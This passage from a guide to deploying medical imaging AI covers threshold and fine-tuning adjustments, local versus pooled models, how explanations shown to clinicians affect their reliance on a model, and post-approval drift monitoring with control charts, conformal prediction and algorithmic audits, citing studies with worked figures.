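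In Granada, the classifiers tended to rank slides in the wrong order when separating harmless from atypical overgrowth of cells, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.41. Recalibration would fit a negative slope to these data and reverse the ranking, which would raise the AUCs to between 0.59 and 0.79. A hospital should not accept that as a repair, because it rests on only 19 slides and nobody knows why the order reversed or whether it would stay reversed. Rejecting the classifiers for this task is safer, but they may still be worth testing for other tasks, since they ranked cancers well in Granada.

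### Fine-tuning on local cases

Fine-tuning continues the network's training on local cases, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has learned. This can improve how the network ranks cases, but the hospital needs the network's weights, which a supplier may not release.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared fine-tuning with simpler options at four English hospital groups. Their small networks used blood tests and vital signs to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients. They tested networks trained at one group on patients at the others in three ways: unchanged, with a threshold reset locally for 85% sensitivity, and fine-tuned on half of the local training data. The table gives the average results, along with the AUC of a network trained only on local patients.

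| Where used | AUC, unchanged | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, local only | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

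Fine-tuning raised AUC at every new hospital, but by no more than 0.02, because these networks already ranked patients well there. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from resetting the threshold, which doesn't require access to the weights. However, lowering the threshold on the same network also flags more healthy patients.

Shenouda and colleagues had a model with more room for improvement, the COVID-19 network whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on later chest X-rays from the same institution, the University of Chicago. They tried four things:

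| What they did | AUC on the later X-rays | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left the model unchanged | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Repeated the last stage of training on 3,771 later patients | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned the finished model on 2,356 later patients | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Retrained on earlier patients with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Retrained on 200 random redraws of the earlier patients | 0.66 on average | 0.65 to 0.67 |

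Repeating the last stage of training made the model worse, perhaps because the original had learned from 6,310 patients at that stage. Fine-tuning kept what the model had learned from those patients, but its gain of 0.03 could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Regularisation, which is meant to stop a network from fitting peculiarities of its training cases, made almost no difference.

The redraws suggest that the original 0.76 was partly luck. On the same earlier test patients, the 200 retrained models had an average AUC of 0.71, and none did better than 0.73. If 0.71 is the fairer starting point, AUC fell by about 0.05 on the later X-rays, not 0.09. However, Shenouda and colleagues drew patients with replacement, so each redraw contained only about 63% of the original patients, and training on fewer distinct patients may have lowered the average. Either way, a hospital should check how reliable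 the original figure was before spending money trying to recover it.

Fine-tuning on very few local images can make a model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model that measures fetal heads on ultrasound. Fine-tuning it on two images from a handheld probe nearly doubled the rate of gross failures. With more images, the error fell by about 0.75 mm each time the local dataset doubled. Even careful hand tracings differed from the clinical record by 10.44 mm, so the quality of the labels limited how much any amount of fine-tuning could help.

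### Local models or general ones

A hospital whose patients are missing from the usual training datasets may do better to build its own model. *The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for former gold miners in southern Africa. Many of them have silicosis, a lung scarring caused by silica dust. On an X-ray, silicosis can hide tuberculosis or look like it. Earlier tests of commercial programs found AUCs above 0.90 for telling one disease from normal lungs. For detecting tuberculosis among miners who had silicosis, tuberculosis or both, the best program reached an AUC of only 0.81.

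Terespolsky and colleagues also ran a public tuberculosis model on about 2,000 miners' X-rays and compared its internal features for these images with those for international X-rays. The international X-rays formed separate groups with and without tuberculosis. The miners' X-rays formed a single cluster, and those without tuberculosis were closer to the international X-rays with the disease than to those without it. In another experiment, halving the image resolution reduced accuracy for silicosis by up to 5% but hardly affected accuracy for tuberculosis, so a design choice that works well for a common disease can make it harder to detect a neglected one.

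They doubt that fine-tuning is enough, because good local data are scarce, the miners have combinations of diseases that the original model rarely met, and the original model's biases can remain after fine-tuning. Companies also have little reason to invest in a disease that is rare in most markets. These are good reasons to collect miners' X-rays and involve local doctors in developing a model, but weaker reasons to train one from scratch, which would take more local data than fine-tuning. The paper doesn't compare a locally trained model with a fine-tuned one, and its map of the images gives only a visual impression, with no statistical test.

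The English results suggest that the better method may depend on the number of local patients. Networks trained only on local patients had the highest AUC at the three larger hospital groups, though they had twice as much local training data as the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned networks did better in Bedfordshire, where the training set had 85 patients with COVID-19, but with 29 positive test cases this could be chance. A network trained on a small local dataset can easily overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in its training cases that don't recur in new patients.

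The alternative is one large model trained at many hospitals, which can learn from more diseased patients and more kinds of scanner. Federated learning lets hospitals train it together by exchanging weights without sharing patient records. But pooling does not always improve results. The network that Yang, Soltan and Clifton trained on all four groups had a lower AUC than the average unchanged network at three of them. They had standardised the pooled training data together but each test set separately, which may have put the pooled network at a disadvantage. A large collection also helps the miners only if it includes people like them.

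One general model is much easier to audit than many local versions. If 50 hospitals each fine-tune it, they have 50 learned rules, and testing one for shortcuts doesn't show what the other 49 rely on. Hospitals that change only the threshold or calibration still share one rule and can share its audit. A model trained at many sites, with a locally chosen threshold, is therefore the sensible starting point for most hospitals. The case for a local model is strongest when other collections lack the disease or combination of diseases, and when several hospitals in the region can pool enough cases to train and test the model.

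### Testing the adjusted model

Any adjustment fits the patients it was based on better than it fits new ones. Shafie and colleagues set the threshold of their comparison model, which was trained with the ordinary loss, to detect at least 98% of cancers in one set of cases, but it detected less than 98% in the remaining cases. In the English study, the researchers reset thresholds for 85% sensitivity and got about 80% in Oxford and Portsmouth. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to test their thresholds on separate women, so their figures for individual machines are probably somewhat optimistic.

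The hospital therefore has to repeat the local test on patients it has not used for the adjustment, preferably later ones. It needs another 139 patients with the disease to get the same precision. If it has too few cases, it can divide them into five parts and, for each part, make the adjustment on the other four and test it on that one. This measures how well the procedure works but does not test the exact threshold or weights the hospital will finally use.

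Which other tests the hospital has to repeat depends on how it adjusted the model. A new threshold changes the errors in every group of patients, so the hospital has to measure sensitivity and specificity by age, sex and scanner again. Fine-tuning also changes the learned rule, so earlier tests for shortcuts no longer apply. If the adjusted model fails and the hospital uses the results to adjust it again, the next test needs new patients, because data from the previous ones shaped the adjustment. The hospital should ask the supplier before making any change, since altering a medical device can have legal consequences.

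## Showing the model's reasons to clinicians

Once a model has passed its local test, the hospital has to decide whether clinicians will see only a flag or also a probability, a heatmap or a written rationale. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But across the explanation methods the study tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

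### What an explanation is meant to achieve

One aim of explaining a model's outputs is to help clinicians catch the wrong ones. To test this, researchers give clinicians the same outputs with and without explanations. The explanations work if clinicians who see them reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting many more of the right ones.

Another aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the model more where it is more accurate. If a model misses 5% of fractures in young adults and 30% in people over 80, clinicians should double-check its negative results more often in the older group. Testing whether trust is calibrated requires comparing, over many cases, how often clinicians follow the model in each group with how often it is correct in that group. To calibrate their trust, clinicians might need to know only the model's accuracy in each group, without an explanation of any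 individual case.

A clinician may also need to justify a decision to a patient or colleague. The stated reason must then match what the model used, and the listener must understand it well enough to question the decision. A test could ask patients why they were offered a biopsy and compare their answers with the actual reasons. Most experiments on explanations measure accuracy or trust, so they provide little evidence on whether explanations help clinicians justify decisions.

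### Heatmaps and a biased model

The best-known experiment on catching errors is a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

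Participants first judged two cases without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
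|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heatmaps did not reliably reduce that harm. Adding them to the biased model produced a gain of 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have prevented anywhere from none of the harm to more than half of it, but almost certainly not all.

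The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps in this experiment highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have taken these highlights as a warning. A heatmap can prevent a mistake only if it contains information about the error and the clinician uses it. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, which involved no clinicians, heatmaps added almost no information about which flags were wrong. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians heatmaps that did contain such information, but most of the harm remained.

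### Where explanations helped

Explanations helped radiologists in a 2024 experiment, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. The radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, using AI advice with or without an explanation. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply a specificity of about 77% with explanations and 68% without.

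The results may differ because of the task. A radiologist can look at a marked area and see whether it contains a lesion, but highlighting an area of lung doesn't settle whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure. Similarly, in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and spot errors in them, but not check how the program classified the cancer as a whole.

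Heatmaps don't always help, even when there is a lesion to find. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRI scans in three steps. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once they also saw a saliency map. The last gain was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the scan again.

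*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from written reasons. In a randomised experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

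However, the formats also differed in how often the advice was right. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the diagnosis alone and 65% with the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. (As they point out, this also removes the cases in which the advice mattered most.)

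They conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians notice errors. The rates at which radiologists followed the advice support this only in comparison with the list:

| Share of radiologists' answers that followed GPT-4 | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
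| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also followed a right diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was wrong, which suggests they weren't checking the reasons carefully. Much of the benefit probably came from better advice. The clearer problem was the list of diagnoses, which seems to have discouraged radiologists from considering others.

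### When reasons reassure too much

Clinicians can check the sources a model cites. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They also rated whether each source supported the model's answer.

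| What physicians did | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer after answering wrongly | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on citations was sensible on average, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and 66% of the others. The danger was in the other 7%, where a wrong answer came with a source that most raters found supportive. The researchers did not randomise which answers came with convincing sources. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously, so the table can't show how much the citations themselves changed anyone's mind.

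The benefit also depends on how often the model is right. Physicians switched to the model's answer in 64% of the cases where only the model was right, and gave up their own answer in 35% of the cases where only they were right. At those rates, the assistance would lower accuracy if the second kind of case were more than 1.8 times as common as the first (0.64/0.35). This study was far from that point, with 48 cases of the second kind and 171 of the first. A hospital where the model does much worse could be closer to it, even though its clinicians would see equally fluent answers.

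Other experiments found that explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) tested 220 physicians on chest X-rays. They trusted local explanations, which concern the particular image, more than global ones, whether or not the advice was correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), whose participants were probably not clinicians, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

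Training clinicians about AI may not prevent over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, cites a trial in which incorrect advice misled physicians who had been taught about AI. The review cautions that such experiments do not show how often over-reliance harms patients in routine care.

### Displayed confidence and the order of reading

A confidence score is easier to justify than a heatmap because a hospital can check it against outcomes. It was also a better guide to which flags were wrong in the study by Chapagai and colleagues. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes hiding advice whose confidence is below a threshold, so that clinicians have fewer doubtful suggestions to verify. The proposal is based on the model's accuracy, not on a trial with clinicians. Clinicians may also take a lack of advice to mean that the patient is healthy, so the screen should distinguish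 "no disease flagged" from "no reliable result".

There is little evidence that showing clinicians a model's confidence improves their decisions. Prinster and colleagues found no evidence that the AI's stated confidence affected how confident physicians felt or how useful they found its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists confidence signals among the features associated with well-calibrated trust, but the studies it covers often combined several features.

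A tool can also show its output either before or after the clinician has made a judgement. Asking for a judgement first seems to make clinicians rely less on the model without helping them tell when it is right. When 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to read X-rays, those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

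*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 physicians did better when they saw an AI's assessment first or second. The AI, a customised version of GPT-4, produced its own assessment, then a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they saw it second. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10. On final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most to patients, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's assessment first.

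The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's assessment included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The program had received the physician's answers before producing its own, and they probably influenced it. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a language model should have the model assess the case without the clinician's answer, then compare the two.

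### Whether clinicians need reasons

The best-known case against relying on explanations is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), in which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians reliable reasons for decisions about individual patients. Because a plausible explanation can falsely reassure clinicians, they would rely on rigorous validation instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) warns that requiring explanations for black-box models means requiring post-hoc ones. Rudin has similar doubts but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

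Another argument for judging a model by testing rather than by explanations comes from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a model has been tested for a specific use, much as a regulator approves a drug for particular conditions.

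The comparison with drugs has limits. A new scanner can change a network's accuracy overnight but doesn't affect how a drug works, so a model needs testing more often than a drug. Showing clinicians the model's reasons might expose a problem between tests. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. If visiting patterns changed, the predictions could become wrong. An explanation made this cue visible, but an auditor could have found it before deployment, and the example doesn't show that clinicians would notice it at the bedside.

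In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against critics. Supporters also appeal to accountability and consent. A doctor who recommends surgery has to justify the decision, and "the computer flagged it" is a poor justification. A patient can't object to the use of their postcode or ethnicity without knowing that the model used it, but a heatmap wouldn't reveal the use of either. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability do not serve patients' interests. For many decisions, a patient may be better served by knowing what the doctor found, how often the model is wrong for similar people and what the alternatives are.

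Several of these disagreements are empirical. Trials can measure whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs, and hospitals can count the errors that validation missed but explanations revealed. Researchers can also test whether clinicians make better decisions with a readable model than with a slightly more accurate black box. Evidence can't settle whether a patient is owed a reason that would not change the outcome, or how much accuracy a hospital may give up to provide one.

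The case for requiring a model to give reasons is stronger when no clinician checks its output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A clinician who makes the decision can often give their own medical reasons, such as a mass visible on the scan. If the model's output is the only reason for an operation, the clinician should be able to say so and state how accurate the model is for similar patients.

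### What to put on the screen

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends telling users a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and evidence, so that they can decide whether to trust, verify or reject its output. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists questions to ask before trusting a tool, including whether its developers studied similar patients and what happens when it is wrong. For the hospital that tested its model on 1,390 patients, a short panel could contain:

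| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended population | Adults having a chest X-ray in the emergency department |
| Local accuracy, if flagged | About 1 in 3 flagged patients here has the disease |
| Local accuracy, if not flagged | About 14 in 1,000 unflagged patients here have the disease |
| Confidence | This patient's estimated risk is 40%; estimates checked against local outcomes in March |
| Known failure groups | Misses more disease in patients over 80; not tested on portable X-rays |

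The clinician needs only the accuracy figure that matches the model's output, so the screen should not show both. If the patient belongs to one of the model's failure groups, the screen should display that prominently, since few clinicians will remember a list of these groups from their training. It should show the model's confidence as a percentage only if the hospital has checked calibration. Otherwise, a flag would be less misleading.

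For findings with a location, an outline can help the clinician find what to examine, but the screen should not present the outline as evidence that the flag is correct. Written answers should link to the exact passage they cite, so that a clinician can check whether it supports the conclusion. When a language model lists several diagnoses, the list should include a clear warning that the right one may be missing.

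The hospital should ask clinicians for a brief judgement of their own before showing them the model's output if they tend to accept wrong outputs or the model is known to fail on certain groups of patients. Showing the output first makes more sense when testing has found that the model is more accurate than the clinicians and that they too often ignore it. If the model sorts the queue, clinicians will know something about its output before they open the image, even if the screen hides it.

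### Testing the display

The hospital can test a display on stored cases before using it with patients. It should randomise clinicians to see the same outputs with or without the explanation, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the results of Spitzer and colleagues. The test should include cases the model got wrong in the local test, especially from patient groups where it does badly, and clinicians should not know which outputs are wrong.

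*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) uses a practical design. Nine readers assessed every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once without AI marks and once with them. Some of the marks were false, and the readers did not know the study's purpose. Each reader served as their own control, so differences in skill between readers mattered less.

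Some deliberately false explanations are also worth including. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons attached to recommended insulin doses in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. If false explanations persuade clinicians as much as genuine ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them judge the output. The hospital should do this only with stored cases and tell the participants afterwards.

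The main results should be the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow and the share of right outputs that they reject. If most outputs are right, overall accuracy can hide a rise in the share of wrong outputs followed. The hospital needs about 140 decisions on wrong outputs with the explanation and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 20% in the share followed. Fourteen clinicians in each group could supply these by judging ten wrong outputs each, but the hospital should recruit somewhat more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

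If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, a test with ten errors would also include 90 correct outputs. Including fewer correct outputs shortens the test but makes the model look less reliable than it is. Clinicians might then be more careful in the test than at work, because trust in automated systems tends to fall quickly after errors (*Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 2026). The hospital should also apply normal time limits, because *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links time pressure to over-reliance. If the explanation does not reduce the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow, the hospital should not count it as a safeguard, even if clinicians like it.

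## Monitoring the model and meeting legal duties after approval

The local test and the test of the display show how the model worked with the patients, machines and staff the hospital had at the time. These change after approval. This change, known as drift, can make the model perform worse even if nobody alters it, so the hospital has to keep measuring its performance.

### What changes after approval

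In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI tool on three years of stored mammograms from 55,916 women in a British breast screening programme. After the mammography machines received a software upgrade during that period, the share of women the tool would have recalled for more tests about tripled. Breast cancer rates don't rise that quickly, so the upgrade had probably changed the images.

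The supplier's threshold was already unsuitable. It would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in that analysis, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. A locally chosen threshold reduced the program's recall rate to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each software version, the program flagged 277 of 303 cancers found at screening (91.4%) and 47 of 138 that appeared between screening rounds (34.1%). The upgrade harmed no one because nobody acted on the program's output, but in live use the extra recalls would have overwhelmed the clinic.

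A similar problem appeared in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a study of Google's mammography system in the NHS. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. (The sensitivities are low partly because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram.) The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting care. Although the first test was large and used patients from the same country, they found a distribution shift and needed a new threshold.

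The supplier may also change the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes that suppliers regularly update authorised mammography programs. An update can rank patients more accurately but also shift their scores, so that the old threshold flags too many or too few women.

The patients, the disease and the diagnostic criteria can also change from year to year, just as they differ between hospitals. Clinicians' behaviour can change too. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists chose whether to use the AI and used it for 56% of the women. If radiologists start to choose it more often for easier or harder cases, the model will be used on a different mix of patients even if the clinic's patients stay the same.

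Clinicians may also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these before the centres began using AI in other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so AI may not be the whole cause. But a hospital that switches off a faulty model can't assume its clinicians will be as accurate as they were before they had it.

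### Choosing what to monitor

No single measurement is both quick and reliable, so a monitoring plan needs several.

| What the hospital measures | Typical delay | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness, software version and share of unreadable images | Hours or days | A scanner upgrade or a broken data feed | Says little about accuracy |
| Share of patients flagged | Days or weeks | A shift in the model's scores | Opposite errors can cancel out |
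| Reference diagnoses | Days for pneumonia, years for some cancers | Sensitivity and specificity | Arrives too late to prevent early harm |
| Random review of unflagged patients | Weeks | Disease that both the model and usual care missed | Finds few cases when the disease is rare |
| How often clinicians reject the output | Days or weeks | A loss of trust, or growing over-reliance | Clinicians may be the ones who are wrong |

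The hospital should calculate these separately for each machine and software version. If one of five equally busy machines starts flagging three times as many patients, the overall rate rises by only 40%, and staff may put that down to a busy month.

Once clinicians can see the model's output, they may order extra tests for flagged patients, which can raise measured sensitivity even if the model hasn't changed. A silent trial avoids this bias. After approval, reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients corrects for it, but is slow to reveal a fall in sensitivity. In the worked example, the model left 1,015 patients unflagged in six months, 14 of whom had the disease. Reviewing one in five would uncover about 6 missed cases a year. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, reviewers would find about 11 a year, and chance alone could produce much of that difference.

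Reviewers can find more missed cases with the same number of reviews by concentrating on patients who scored just below the threshold. For example, they could review half of these patients and one in twenty of the others, then estimate the total by counting each missed case in the first group twice and each one in the second group twenty times. They should still review some low scorers, because a model that has started to fail may give sick patients very low scores.

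### A control limit, worked through

Some variation from month to month is chance. A control chart separates it from changes worth investigating by setting limits around the usual rate. If the model normally flags a share p of patients and sees n patients a month, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

In an illustrative example, a programme screens 2,000 women a month, and the model flagged 4% of them over a stable year. That rate is realistic, since radiologists in the German study recalled 37.4 of every 1,000 women when they used AI. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so limits three standard errors either side of 4% are 2.7% and 5.3%. The programme investigates if the model flags fewer than 54 women or more than 106 in a month. Chance alone causes a false alarm in about three months in a thousand.

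A threefold rise, like the one de Vries and colleagues found, would mean about 240 flags a month. Checking weekly would catch the rise sooner. With 500 women a week, the upper limit is 33 flags, and the model would produce about 60. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate rises from 4% to 5%, the model flags about 100 women a month, and each month's count has only a one-in-four chance of crossing the monthly limit.

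A cumulative sum detects such a small rise earlier. Each month, the programme subtracts 90 (halfway between 80 and 100) from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the alarm is set to go off when the total exceeds 15, the programme would detect the rise after about two months on average, compared with four months using the simple limits.

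Narrower limits also catch changes sooner, but they cause more false alarms. With limits of two standard errors, each measure has about a 5% chance of a false alarm every month. A hospital that follows ten independent measures would have at least one false alarm in about 40% of months, and staff would soon stop investigating alarms.

The lower limit on flags deserves as much attention as the upper one, because clinicians complain when flags triple but may welcome a month with hardly any, even though the model could be missing most of the cancers.

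After an alarm, the programme should check the log of upgrades and compare machines, and a clinician should look at some of the affected images. If patients could be harmed in the meantime, the programme should return to ordinary reading until it has finished investigating. It should change the threshold only after testing the new one on labelled cases, because simply forcing the flag rate back to 4% would hide the problem if the model no longer ranked patients properly.

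### Why inputs can change without accuracy falling, and the reverse

When an alarm reports a change in the inputs, the change is often harmless. A new scanner might add a wider black border that the model's software crops off, or the patients might be younger but no harder to diagnose. Large samples also make trivial changes statistically significant. With 25,000 images from before a change and 25,000 from after it, a difference in average brightness of only 0.02 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.03.

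Accuracy can also fall while every chart stays level. Suppose the model flags 80 women a month, 12 of whom have cancer. After a change in the images, it still flags 80 a month, but only 4 have cancer. The flag rate is the same, and average brightness might be too, because it captures little of what is in an image. Checks on inputs also miss concept shift, such as a change in diagnostic criteria. The hospital should therefore treat an input alarm as a reason to check accuracy, and check it regularly even without an alarm.

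### Warnings about individual patients

Monitoring measures the model's performance over many patients, while other methods mark individual cases for extra care. The simplest uses the confidence margin, which is the distance between the patient's score and the threshold. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the margin was a better warning of wrong flags than heatmaps were. But a wide margin doesn't guarantee a correct result, because a network can give a score far from the threshold to an image unlike any in its training data.

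Out-of-distribution detection measures how unusual an input is, for example by the distance between the model's internal features for that image and those for the training images. A hospital might set the alarm to sound for 5% of ordinary patients, but this controls only the false alarm rate, and only while the ordinary patients stay the same. The method can't guarantee that the model is wrong about unusual images or right about familiar-looking ones. If the alarm sounded for half the patients after a scanner upgrade, that would be a useful sign that something had changed, but clinicians still wouldn't know which diagnoses to doubt.

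Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. The model returns a set of possible answers, and the hospital uses labelled patients to decide which answers go into the set. Suppose the hospital has 99 patients with the disease and 99 without it. It finds the tenth-lowest predicted probability of disease among those with the disease, say 0.30, and the tenth-highest among those without it, say 0.60.

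| Predicted probability | Answers in the set | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | No disease | Follows its procedure for unflagged patients |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Disease, no disease | Refers the case to a clinician |
| Above 0.60 | Disease | Follows its procedure for flagged patients |

The 99 diseased patients' probabilities divide the scale into 100 gaps. The probability for a new diseased patient from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten of the gaps lie below 0.30, so the chance that the clinic receives only "no disease" for this patient is 10%. This holds for any model, though a poor one will return both answers for more patients.

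The guarantee is an average over possible groups of 99, and for one particular group the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 patients would include about 99 healthy people whose only answer is "disease" and at most 10 sick ones, so the guarantee does not mean that 90% of patients with that answer are ill.

Calculating the limits separately for diseased and disease-free patients protects the guarantee if the disease merely becomes more common, but not if it starts to look different. If an upgrade lowered sick patients' scores, 25% of them might fall below 0.30, and nothing in their results would warn the clinician. The hospital would have to recalculate the limits from newly labelled patients.

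Whichever warning the hospital uses, a clinician usually has to take over the doubtful cases. If, for example, the model handles 80% of patients and is right about 96% of them, and clinicians are right about 85% of the rest, overall accuracy is 93.8%. The hospital has to measure the clinicians' accuracy on the referred cases, which are likely to be the hardest. If the patient population changes, the number of referrals can rise beyond what the clinic can handle, or stay the same while the model makes more mistakes on the patients it still diagnoses.

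### The medical algorithmic audit

Monitoring can show that something is wrong, but somebody still has to find out what it is and decide what to do. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for this that hospitals can use before and after deployment. They consider the audit a joint responsibility of developers and users.

The auditors first define what the model is for, who uses it, on which patients, and what benefit the hospital expects. They then map the steps from taking the image to treating the patient and list how each could fail. To set priorities, they use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. This usually means scoring each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores.

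For a hip-fracture model, a fracture missed beside a metal implant might score 8 × 3 × 7 = 168, and a false alarm caused by a skin fold 3 × 6 × 2 = 36. The auditors would therefore test for the missed fractures first. But the product is only a crude guide. A failure that could kill but is rare and easy to notice might score only 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, so the auditors should examine every potentially fatal failure, whatever its score.

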